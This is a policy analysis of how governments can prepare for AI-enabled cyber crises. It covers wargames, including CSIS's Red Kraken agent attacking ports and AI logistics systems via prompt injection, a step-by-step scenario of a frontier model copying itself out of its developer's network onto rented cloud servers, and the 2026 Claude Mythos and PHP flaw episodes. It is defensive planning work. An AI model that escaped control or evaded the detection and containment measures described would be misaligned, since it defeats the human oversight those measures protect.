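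RAND ran Cyber Surprise six times, and the players struggled to decide how to deal with allies and what to disclose. An ally that receives a warning can protect its networks, including any that American forces rely on. But each additional government that knows makes a leak more likely, and a leak could reveal to Beijing what the Americans had discovered and how. Companies need a warning too, because they own most of the ports, railways and other infrastructure at risk. A public announcement would reach them all at once, but it might also frighten the public and push the president to respond before anyone knew how far the intruders had got.

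A threat to nuclear forces would make both decisions harder. Some allies have no nuclear weapons because they rely on American ones. If Washington told them that a Chinese AI might have got into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), they could doubt that protection. If Washington kept quiet and they found out, they might doubt the protection even more. A committee can't settle this well in two hours, and it would do no better in a real crisis unless someone had already worked out which allies to tell and when.

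### Red Kraken

CSIS tested a narrower problem, defending the transport networks that American forces would need to reach Taiwan. On 21 July 2026, it ran a game for members and staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives. A bipartisan group played the US government against Red Kraken, an AI agent playing the Chinese government that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

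The game began in the summer of 2027 with China's largest military exercise yet around Taiwan. It effectively cut the island off, although Beijing avoided the word "blockade". American officials could not tell whether China wanted to intimidate Taiwan, blockade it or invade. They also suspected Chinese hackers of targeting ports, railways and airports, sometimes to disrupt them immediately and sometimes to keep access for later.

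According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional: ports, ship tracking, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and the data it uses: stolen credentials, misinformation, false sensor readings, logistics software, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker). A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

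| Move | American defence | Red Kraken's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divided between traditional infrastructure and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, with key commercial services exposed | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and the government |
| 3 | A broad range of targets | Undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand and route cargo |

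The attack disrupted the ports for roughly three to five days, while rail and air transport kept running. CSIS argues that even three days could matter, because congestion at a few terminals spreads to lorries, trains and warehouses just when Washington has to decide whether to send its forces. By the third move, Red Kraken had switched from stopping shipments to corrupting the information used to plan them.

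CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow an American deployment while keeping its own intentions unclear, and that an adaptive agent makes such games more realistic. The first conclusion is plausible and resembles what officials say about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has spent years getting into American infrastructure. But the rules of the game had already determined much of the outcome.

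Red Kraken chose its attacks after the Americans had placed their defences, which gives the attacker a large advantage. If each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten surfaces, the attacker needs five to win one, so it can win four. No other arrangement holds it to fewer, because moving tokens to one surface makes another easier to win. To make all ten safe, the defenders would need 18 tokens on each, or 180 in total, nine times as many as the attacker has. With roughly equal numbers of tokens, Red Kraken was bound to win at least one surface, however well the lawmakers played.

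The rule has some basis, since real attackers often look for the weakest point, but it leaves out defences that protect many systems at once. Each token in the game protected only one surface. A port, a railway and a software supplier could all use the phishing-resistant logins and unalterable backups that CSIS itself recommends.

The claim that Red Kraken was effective at mimicking Beijing also needs better evidence. CSIS compared the agent's choices with past Chinese operations, but an agent trained on those operations ought to resemble them. The 150 or so documented cases include only operations that somebody detected and attributed to China. If Chinese hackers have methods that nobody has caught, or are saving different ones for a war, the agent could not have learned them.

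None of the ten surfaces belonged to the nuclear forces, so the game provides no evidence about how a cyberattack could lead to a nuclear crisis. The game's date is also not a forecast. Defense One reported that American intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

### What a few runs can and cannot establish

Table-top exercises are good at revealing what nobody has prepared. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one such gap. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for cyberattacks. The governments depended on what the model's developer chose to share. A government can check whether it has the legal power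 to demand that information, and if it does not, the gap is real even if the scenario is unlikely.

The players can also notice that they are improvising a procedure. In RAND's robot insurgency exercise, players stressed the need to prepare a response plan before a crisis. This point is more persuasive to a minister who has just spent two hours in an exercise without such a plan.

Some exercises influence policy quickly. In May 2026 the US Army and technology executives played through a dire scenario set in 2027, and the Army then began considering a policy that would give the AI agents defending its networks more autonomy in wartime (Breaking Defense, 2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that people might accept more risk under attack than in peacetime. This makes sense for an ordinary network, but if a network is linked to nuclear forces, there could be reason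 to accept less risk in a crisis, when an agent's mistake would do the most harm. An exercise will bring out that conflict only if someone responsible for the nuclear forces takes part.

The players' recommendations are weaker evidence than the gaps they found, because other players might have recommended something else. In another *Infinite Potential* exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times, China announced a crash programme to build AGI while an American company claimed to have it already. The players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found much the same in ten runs of an exercise about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants. Their advice depended on judgements such as whether AI fundamentally changed the threat or merely added to existing ones.

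More runs would help only a little. If all six groups in an exercise chose the same response, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 61 per cent of similar groups would choose it too, but more than a third might still choose differently. That calculation also treats the players as a random sample of the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, when they are people the organisers invited who had two hours free. Results from a single event are even less reliable. In a NATO exercise described by FDD (2026), an American think tank, the Ukrainian teams worked faster and had stronger AI skills. The NATO teams still won by defending critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios, but would have lost the exercise if they had failed in one more.

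Repeating the exercise would not show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers start every run by declaring that it has happened, so forecasters have to estimate its likelihood separately. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about such an attack on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026, in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It collected 327 forecasts from 67 people. The question counted only attacks that somebody had attributed to a state, and attribution was the step that delayed the players who had to "hurry up and wait".

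The two methods would be more useful together. An exercise could identify the decisions that most affect how a crisis develops, such as whether to raise the nuclear alert after finding an intruder in a warning system. Forecasters could then estimate how likely each choice is and how much a working hotline would change the odds. To test the most dangerous case, the organisers would also have to give the players a realistic deadline, because a two-hour session is nearly five times as long as a missile's flight.

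## Turning scenarios into preparations

Ministers can learn from an exercise that they have no plan, but not which preparations to pay for. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's robot insurgency exercise wanted a response plan, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and stronger critical infrastructure. Players facing a different crisis would have asked for different preparations, and no government can afford all of them.

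*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence planning to help governments choose preparations. Planners collect many different scenarios, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and look for the abilities that many scenarios require. They don't first have to agree on which scenario is most likely.

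Governments more often start from likelihood. Britain ranks national risks by likelihood and impact, and pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not account for people who spread a virus without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19. The ranking also covers only the next two to five years and leaves out risks that officials rate below one in 100,000 a year, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The register includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, so the register has no obvious place for a sudden crisis caused by an AI agent.

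### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control, and concentration of power. For each class they picked three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. The cyber features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI takes the decisive step alone or a person approves it. The team looked for scenarios to fit each combination and preferred the more severe ones when several fit. One scenario per combination would give 32 across the four classes, but the finished library has 28 by one of the team's counts and 29 by another.

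The team then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with something to act on. "Contain" paired with "compute", for example, means being able to cut an AI agent off from the computers it runs on. Raters judge each capability against each scenario on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater judges | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
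| Deployable | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Whether the response would fail without it, because nothing could replace it | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far it would change the course of the crisis | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm its use would cause | 1 to 3 |

A government uses these ratings by choosing a rule and counting the scenarios in which a capability meets it. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts if it applies, is at least moderately effective and does not cause severe harm. Under the worst-case rule, it counts only if the scenario threatens human survival and the capability is necessary and at least moderately effective. The team does not add the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the difference between a harmless measure that helps a little and a drastic one that ends the crisis but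 does lasting damage.

### An escaped model, step by step

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself out of its developer's network onto rented cloud computers. The example's three cyber features are unintended harm, a capability that few actors have, and an AI that acts alone. To prepare for this scenario, officials have to work out who would detect the copying, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers would let the agency order a cloud company to shut the model down.

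The ratings depend on the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and its action could reach the target. Suppose the model gets out on a Monday, the developer notices on Tuesday, and investigators identify the cloud company hosting it on Wednesday. By the following Monday, the model has copied itself to a second company abroad.

A shutdown order is needed from the first Monday, but nobody knows where to send one until Wednesday, so raters would judge its effectiveness as of Wednesday. The order would lose much of its value after that weekend, so they would also judge whether the government could improvise it by then. If ministers could not find a legal basis and serve the order within about four days, they would need the power beforehand.

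Going through the rest of the scenario in the same way produces a list that officials could act on. The dates and preparations here are illustrative:

| When | Capability | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the escape | Monitor (models) | Records of who and what can reach the model's weights |
| Tuesday | Detect (models) | A duty on developers to report, and a contact point that answers at night |
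| Tuesday | Mobilise (institutions) | A lead agency, with a named official and a deputy |
| Wednesday | Trace (compute) | An agreed way for cloud companies to search for suspicious rentals |
| Wednesday | Contain (compute) | A legal power to order a shutdown, and somebody on call to approve it |
| By the weekend | Act jointly (foreign governments) | Contacts in countries that host large data centres |
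| The following weeks | Restore (infrastructure) | Spare staff and backups that the model could not reach |

Naming a lead agency is easy, but obtaining power over cloud companies probably requires legislation. A government that took only the easy steps might trace the model on Wednesday but be unable to stop it from leaving. The rating method can obscure this, because raters judge each step in a response on the assumption that the later steps will work. Tracing would therefore get a good rating even in a country with no power to act on what the investigators found.

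### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They therefore present the results as an illustration of the method.

The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if rankings stay this stable, a government could start preparing before it had settled how much risk to accept. However, some of the agreement comes from how the team wrote the rules, which overlap heavily. For example, anything that passes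 the "do-no-harm" rule also passes the "no-regret" rule.

In most scenarios, a government could have improvised only one of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 per cent. It was narrowest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent, because institutions already deal with hacking.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working when needed, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the combined chance rises to 89 per cent. A government that buys only half of the capabilities might get much less than half of the protection.

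Mengesha and colleagues also found that the number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much among scenarios in one threat class as it did between classes. They conclude that features such as whether the AI acts alone are a better guide for planners than labels such as "cyber". They chose scenarios within each class to differ as much as possible, so they were bound to find a lot of variation. The result is still a good reason not to write a single plan for "the AI cyberattack". A plan for criminals who use AI to attack hospitals would leave out most of what officials would need against the escaped model.

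### American and British precedents

The US Department of Homeland Security derived a similar list, the Target Capabilities List of 2007, from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have appeared in 80 per cent of the scenarios, while one useful in every other kind of emergency would have appeared in only 20 per cent. The scenarios then stayed fixed and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

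Their own library doesn't fully avoid this problem. If every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios effectively sets the weights. A planner who thinks AI-enabled cyberattacks are ten times as likely as a seizure of power would want the ratings to reflect that, but adding probabilities would bring back the predictions the method was meant to avoid. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and respond that anyone can at least see which features they chose.

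Britain's National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with the worst cases planners consider plausible. The 2026 assessment is the first for which the Cabinet Office set up a team to challenge the findings. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't check how well prepared the government thinks it is. Mengesha and colleagues see it as the natural place to plan for sudden AI crises, but no institution is responsible for working out which capabilities such crises would require across departments.

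### RAND's questions and the four layers

Officials can also start from the decisions they control. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers questions to guide policymakers who expect AI systems to plan and carry out cyberattacks but don't know when or how well they will do it. The questions cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies.

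In the escaped-model example, finance officials would want to know whether they could freeze the account that pays for the cloud computers, and diplomats would want to know whom to call about the second company. Unlike a matrix of 65 capabilities, organising the work this way shows who is responsible for each decision, but it is less helpful for deciding which gap to close first. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more wargames, a larger pool of government AI experts, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence.

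The IAPS researchers who forecast the arrival of HACCAs sorted countermeasures by the stage at which they would act:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of capable agents to malicious groups | Protecting model weights, giving trusted defenders access first |
| Defend | Leave fewer weaknesses to attack | Automated patching, secure AI-written code |
| Detect | Find agents that are operating | Decoy systems, shared threat reports |
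| Disrupt | Stop or weaken an operation under way | Cutting off computing power and money |

IAPS argues for using all four measures because no single one is likely to stop a sophisticated agent. If each measure independently stopped 40 per cent of the attacks that reached it, the four together would stop 87 per cent (1 − 0.6⁴). The measures are not fully independent, though. An agent that used stolen cloud accounts, for example, might get past both detection and financial controls. IAPS describes the measures as starting points that nobody has yet validated against such agents.

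Detection has received the most detailed follow-up. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect attacks by AI agents to be much harder to detect than conventional ones. They propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry credentials that operators can check, so that agents without them stand out. They also want decoys to attract agents, AI to sort security alerts, a standard form for model providers to report threats, and an exchange where AI and cloud companies can act together against attacks at their source.

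### Measures for every future and for the extreme one

The seven recommendations in the IAPS report differ in how much they depend on extreme events. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Recommendation | If AI only makes familiar attacks more common | If an agent escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Track and forecast agents' abilities and spread | Useful | Useful |
| Share information about incidents involving agents | Useful | Essential |
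| Fund research on countering autonomous attacks | Useful | Useful |
| Harden critical services, especially poorly funded ones | Essential | Useful, because it limits the damage |
| Tighten access to models, computing power and payments | Useful against criminals | Essential |
| Fund research on keeping control of a state's own agents | Of little use | Essential |
| Set legal limits and require senior approval for risky operations | Of little use | Useful mainly for prevention |

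The pilot results are consistent with this. Most of the 13 capabilities were useful in disasters much less severe than the worst scenarios. The capabilities needed only in the worst scenarios were all ways to contain an AI by acting on compute, models, systems in use or infrastructure. This distinction is least reliable for cyberattacks, because the team had not rated how severe the cyber scenarios were.

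A short list of preparations makes the extreme case easier to budget for, but containment measures can do harm if used by mistake. Patching a hospital's computers unnecessarily wastes some time, whereas an unnecessary data centre shutdown might halt work at the hospitals, banks and emergency services that rent space there. Governments should therefore spend early on hardening systems and sharing information. For containment, they should focus more on deciding who may order it and under what conditions.

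### Deciding before the crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that everyone invests too little in preparing to respond because the benefits spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations. It recommends borrowing from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and critical infrastructure, where organisations make commitments in advance, agree on shared procedures and keep permanent forums for coordination.

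Triggers are one way to make such a commitment. A government might decide that if a test shows an agent surviving on rented computers while defenders try to remove it, cloud companies will begin extra checks within 48 hours. The checks would not depend on a forecast of when agents will reach that level. But the parties may disagree about whether an agent has reached it, and AI developers have published thresholds that differ substantially. The capability matrix does not resolve this because Mengesha and colleagues chose not to specify triggers.

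How much of a response should be automatic depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a trigger goes off wrongly once a year and the real event occurs once in 50 years. If the automatic response is extra monitoring that costs £200,000, false alarms cost £10m for every real event, so the response has to save at least that much to be worthwhile. A shutdown that costs £100m would have to save £5bn. It makes sense to automate cheap, reversible steps and let a person decide on drastic ones.

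That person needs standing authority, meaning a legal power they already hold and can use at once. If copies of an escaped agent doubled every three days, a government that took ten days to obtain a shutdown order would face eight times as many copies as one that took a single day. Parliament could limit the power by making it lapse after a few days and requiring a judge to review each use. Britain already assigns each major risk to a lead department. Its review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the country's framework for crisis response, would be a good place to decide who can give orders to cloud companies.

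However, national powers apply only within a country's borders. In the European exercises run by Shamir and colleagues, international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and players wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. The exercises also suggested that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get information from AI developers, which might be faster than passing a law.

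The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, but a crisis like the escaped model would also need people who understand AI agents and cloud systems. *Project proposal scenario analysis group for AI safety*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that AI safety organisations might one day keep a reserve workforce and a fund for crises. A government could do the same. Employing 200 specialists permanently at £120,000 each would cost £24m a year, while paying them £10,000 each to train and stay available would cost £2m. However, many of them would work for the companies under attack, so far fewer than 200 might be available when their own employers needed them.

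### The break-even sum

A measure pays for itself if the loss it prevents in an average year is at least as large as its yearly cost. If it costs £60m a year and guards against a £50bn loss, it has to reduce the yearly chance of that loss by £60m ÷ £50bn = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. A reduction from 1 per cent to 0.88 per cent would be enough. How demanding that is depends on how likely the loss was to begin with:

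| Yearly chance without the measure | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than all of it |
| 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 24% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 3% | 4% |

If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the measure can't pay for itself, because the entire expected loss is only £50m a year. The size of the loss matters just as much. If it were £10bn, the measure would have to reduce the annual chance by 0.6 percentage points to pay for itself.

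Officials can translate a change of 0.12 points, which nobody can observe directly, into something they can examine. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody attempts such an attack, and that half of all attempts would succeed, which gives the 1 per cent. The measure then has to lower the success rate from 50 to 44 per cent. Tests in which friendly hackers attack the system with and without the measure could provide some evidence of whether it does.

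The measure is easier to justify if it also prevents ordinary losses. If it prevented £45m of them a year, the rare event would have to justify only the remaining £15m, and a reduction of 0.03 points would be enough. This is the strongest financial argument for no-regret measures, because a planner who is wrong about the extreme case still recovers most of the cost.

### Three objections

Planners tend to prepare for the scenario they wrote. British officials did so with influenza, and terrorism dominated the American list. Mengesha and colleagues reply that a wide range of scenarios makes this mistake less likely and that a list of capabilities is useful for more than one scenario. They also compared their library with five possible futures that the British government published for 2030, and every scenario fitted at least two. But only 14 per cent fitted the future in which AI progresses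 slowly, so the list still depends on assumptions about the pace of AI progress. A better test would be to take a real incident missing from the library, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and check whether the listed capabilities would have been enough to deal with it.

A wide library of scenarios also doesn't show what happens if two crises happen at once. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticises British plans because they treat power cuts, water shortages and cyberattacks separately, when one could set off another. The capability matrix has the same weakness. Raters consider one scenario at a time, so they can count the same 200 specialists as available in all of them.

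The second objection is that spending on rare events takes money from basic security. The break-even calculation understates this problem because it compares the measure with doing nothing. If spending £60m a year on patching and backups in small hospitals would prevent £150m in ordinary losses, a specialised measure with the same budget has to prevent at least as much, which means reducing the chance of the £50bn loss by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.12. Supporters of preparedness can reply that much of what they recommend is basic security, and that appointing lead agencies and checking contacts costs little. That is a good answer for most of their recommendations, but not for research on kill switches or a standing team to trace agents, which have to be justified against spending on hospital backups.

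Plans also go out of date within months. A plan written in June 2025 would have assumed that no AI could get through a simulated corporate network alone, and within a year one had done so. Technical details, such as which models to watch, may last only until the next release, while a government's need to know who can order a cloud company to act will last for years. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the scenarios and ratings whenever agreed signs appear. Reviewers should pay particular attention to the "deployable" ratings. If agents began to spread in two days instead of a week, a shutdown power that took four days to arrange would become too slow.

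### What governments have funded and enacted

Britain has announced a good deal of money. A minister told the UK Parliament that over £210m would support the Government Cyber Action Plan, under which a new Government Cyber Unit holds departments to account for their security. In the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister announced another £90m and called basic cyber hygiene "the absolute minimum" for any serious organisation. More followed in October, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out:

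| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing and research on AI capabilities and risks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to defend British networks, with £25m of it for a fund open to British companies |

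In July, the NCSC asked AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help build Cyber Shield, which it described as a national-scale effort to find and reduce cyber risk, SecurityWeek reports. Its total budget is £60m, which would come to £20m a year if spread over three years. Reducing the chance of a £50bn loss by 0.04 percentage points would justify that yearly spending. Cyber Shield should also prevent some ordinary attacks, so the reduction needed is probably smaller.

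These programmes mostly belong to the defend and detect layers and would be useful in almost any future. Containment depends more on law than on money, and legal progress has been slower. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in 2025, was still before Parliament in mid-November 2026, and a Lords committee thought its security standards did not go far enough, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (National Resilience Committee, 2026) calls for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a single national strategy, and legal duties for businesses that the country depends on.

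Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the incident-reporting article of the EU's AI Act has applied since August. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that each law relies on the government being able to trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports.

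Britain's plan for protecting the wider economy is also late. The government first meant to publish its National Cyber Action Plan by the end of 2025. It postponed the launch in July 2026 and again in November, and officials were then aiming for 9 December (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

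## Two tests of preparation in 2026: Claude Mythos and the PHP flaws

While Britain was postponing its plan, two events tested the existing arrangements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model with an unprecedented ability to find software flaws, and gave selected defenders access first. In October two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, needed emergency fixes after researchers using AI showed how dangerous they were. Neither event became a disaster, partly because of luck.

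### Who got Claude Mythos first

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, says Anthropic offered them free use worth $100m, and calls the programme a departure from how companies had released such models.

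Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company was adding about 150 more organisations.

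The partners found 10,000 flaws, but each flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. That averages 200 flaws per partner, or about 25 a week. At that rate, if a partner could fix ten a week, it would have found 225 after nine weeks and fixed 90, leaving 135 open. Starting with the largest software makers was sensible because their fixes protect everyone who installs updates. But people who update slowly may be worse off for a while, because attackers can study each fix to learn about the flaw.

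### How long the head start lasted

Different groups caught up with the first partners at different times:

| Who caught up | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's trend for hacking ability | By May | One to two months |
| The public, using a version with safeguards | 9 June | Nine weeks |
| Anyone with a downloadable model, if these stay four to seven months behind | August to November | Four to seven months |

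The June date comes from mythos.one, an unofficial website, so it may not be exact. According to the site, the public model, Fable 5, passed risky requests to a weaker model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. If the date is right, the organisations that joined on 2 June got access only a week before the public, although they still had fewer restrictions. Anthropic has since made the programme permanent, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

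Governments reacted at about the same pace. AISI tested the model within weeks, and Anthropic worked with the US government before expanding the programme in June. The Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning on 22 June, 11 weeks after the announcement and probably about two weeks after the public release, so organisations that waited for the warning had no head start.

Early access also didn't guarantee that a program's maintainers could use that access well. The PHP project had its code scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, but it didn't make the October flaws its top priority until August, after further reports.

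Much of the response to Mythos was improvised. Anthropic had partners, money and a reason for delaying release ready on the first day, but it quadrupled the number of organisations with access within two months and later replaced the access rules. Luckily, the first company known to have such a model chose to hold it back. A government could not have counted on that, and a criminal group or hostile state with the same model would have had no reason to announce it.

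### Whether forecasters saw it coming

The 2025 assessment by Britain's NCSC was right to give most weight to AI that helps hackers find and exploit flaws. But it gave no probability that a model would find serious flaws in every major operating system by spring 2026, so nobody can score how well it predicted that event.

The trend that Ee and colleagues used gives a hacking time horizon of about three hours by April 2026. Lyptus's figure for the best models of February shows that the trend was still roughly right then. However, Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest tasks suggest a horizon of at least 12 hours, which is two doublings above the trend, or about 16 months early. The tests differed, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but a forecaster with a good trend line would still have been surprised.

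Someone watching only CyberGym, a test using flaws in real software, would have seen steady progress and missed the more important change in Claude Mythos Preview. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, compared with 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also turned 72.4 per cent of the flaws it identified into working attacks, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do.

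### A known weakness in PHP

PHP's developers had known about the problem behind one of the October flaws since 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed it while fixing something that outside auditors had reported. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The possible fixes risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash servers or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this "a structural failure". Schelling counted such delays, in which internal disagreement prolongs decisions, as part of surprise.

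On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security company auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported that an outsider could use the weakness to run programs on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. In PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer, who helps manage PHP's releases, says people had known about the weakness for two years but lacked the staff time to deal with it, so he objects to the idea that AI simply found it. AI helped show that the weakness was exploitable, which settled the argument about whether to fix it.

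The foundation was better staffed by then. It had set up a security team in May with a grant, partly because it expected AI to bring more reports of flaws. Those reports came, and between July and October PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Scherzer joined in September to help with the extra work, as Barron (2026) describes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*. His job was to handle improvements that did not count as security flaws, but six weeks later he was publishing the emergency fixes. On 14 October, in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) was still asking for money and warning that the risk of attacks would grow without it.

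### The leak

PHP planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, and everyone who knew about the flaws was supposed to keep them secret until then. Large web hosts and software distributors received the fixes early so that they could protect their customers. But at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the forum Hacker News that cited a "reliable source". The poster had not known about the restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

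Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the video sped up others' attempts to build an attack. PHP moved its release up by a day but could not publish immediately because it was still packaging the fixes.

Official warnings therefore came before a patch was available. That evening CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, issued *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). It gave no technical details beyond a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 and a warning that every version since PHP 5 might be affected. CERT-EU told organisations to prepare to patch at once and, if they couldn't, to consider cutting their applications off from the internet. Britain's NCSC also told organisations to prepare, in *Critical security issue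 affecting PHP*. The US National Security Agency urged them to take unpatched systems offline, according to Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026). Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites.

Chainguard, a security company that distributes software packages, published versions containing the fix several hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it. The foundation has the better case, because the early release protected only Chainguard's own customers, and the foundation had found that none of the attacks it checked worked. A rule agreed beforehand, such as everyone releasing the fix a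 set number of hours after a leak, could have avoided the dispute.

PHP published the fixes at about 13:35 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak began. Scherzer pushed out the changes himself after four hours' sleep, and two people who package PHP for Linux systems interrupted their holidays. The team also provided fixes for three older versions it no longer supported. In *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, Stewart (2026) could tell WordPress.com customers the same day that they needed to do nothing. Other operators were less prepared and, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

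### Attacks and damage

Someone outside the circle apparently knew about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon saw more attempts on the morning of 21 October, apparently from several groups, but could not say whether any would have worked on a real system. Scherzer had seen no sign of attacks before the release. Both accounts could be true, since a failed attempt on a decoy would leave no victim to report it.

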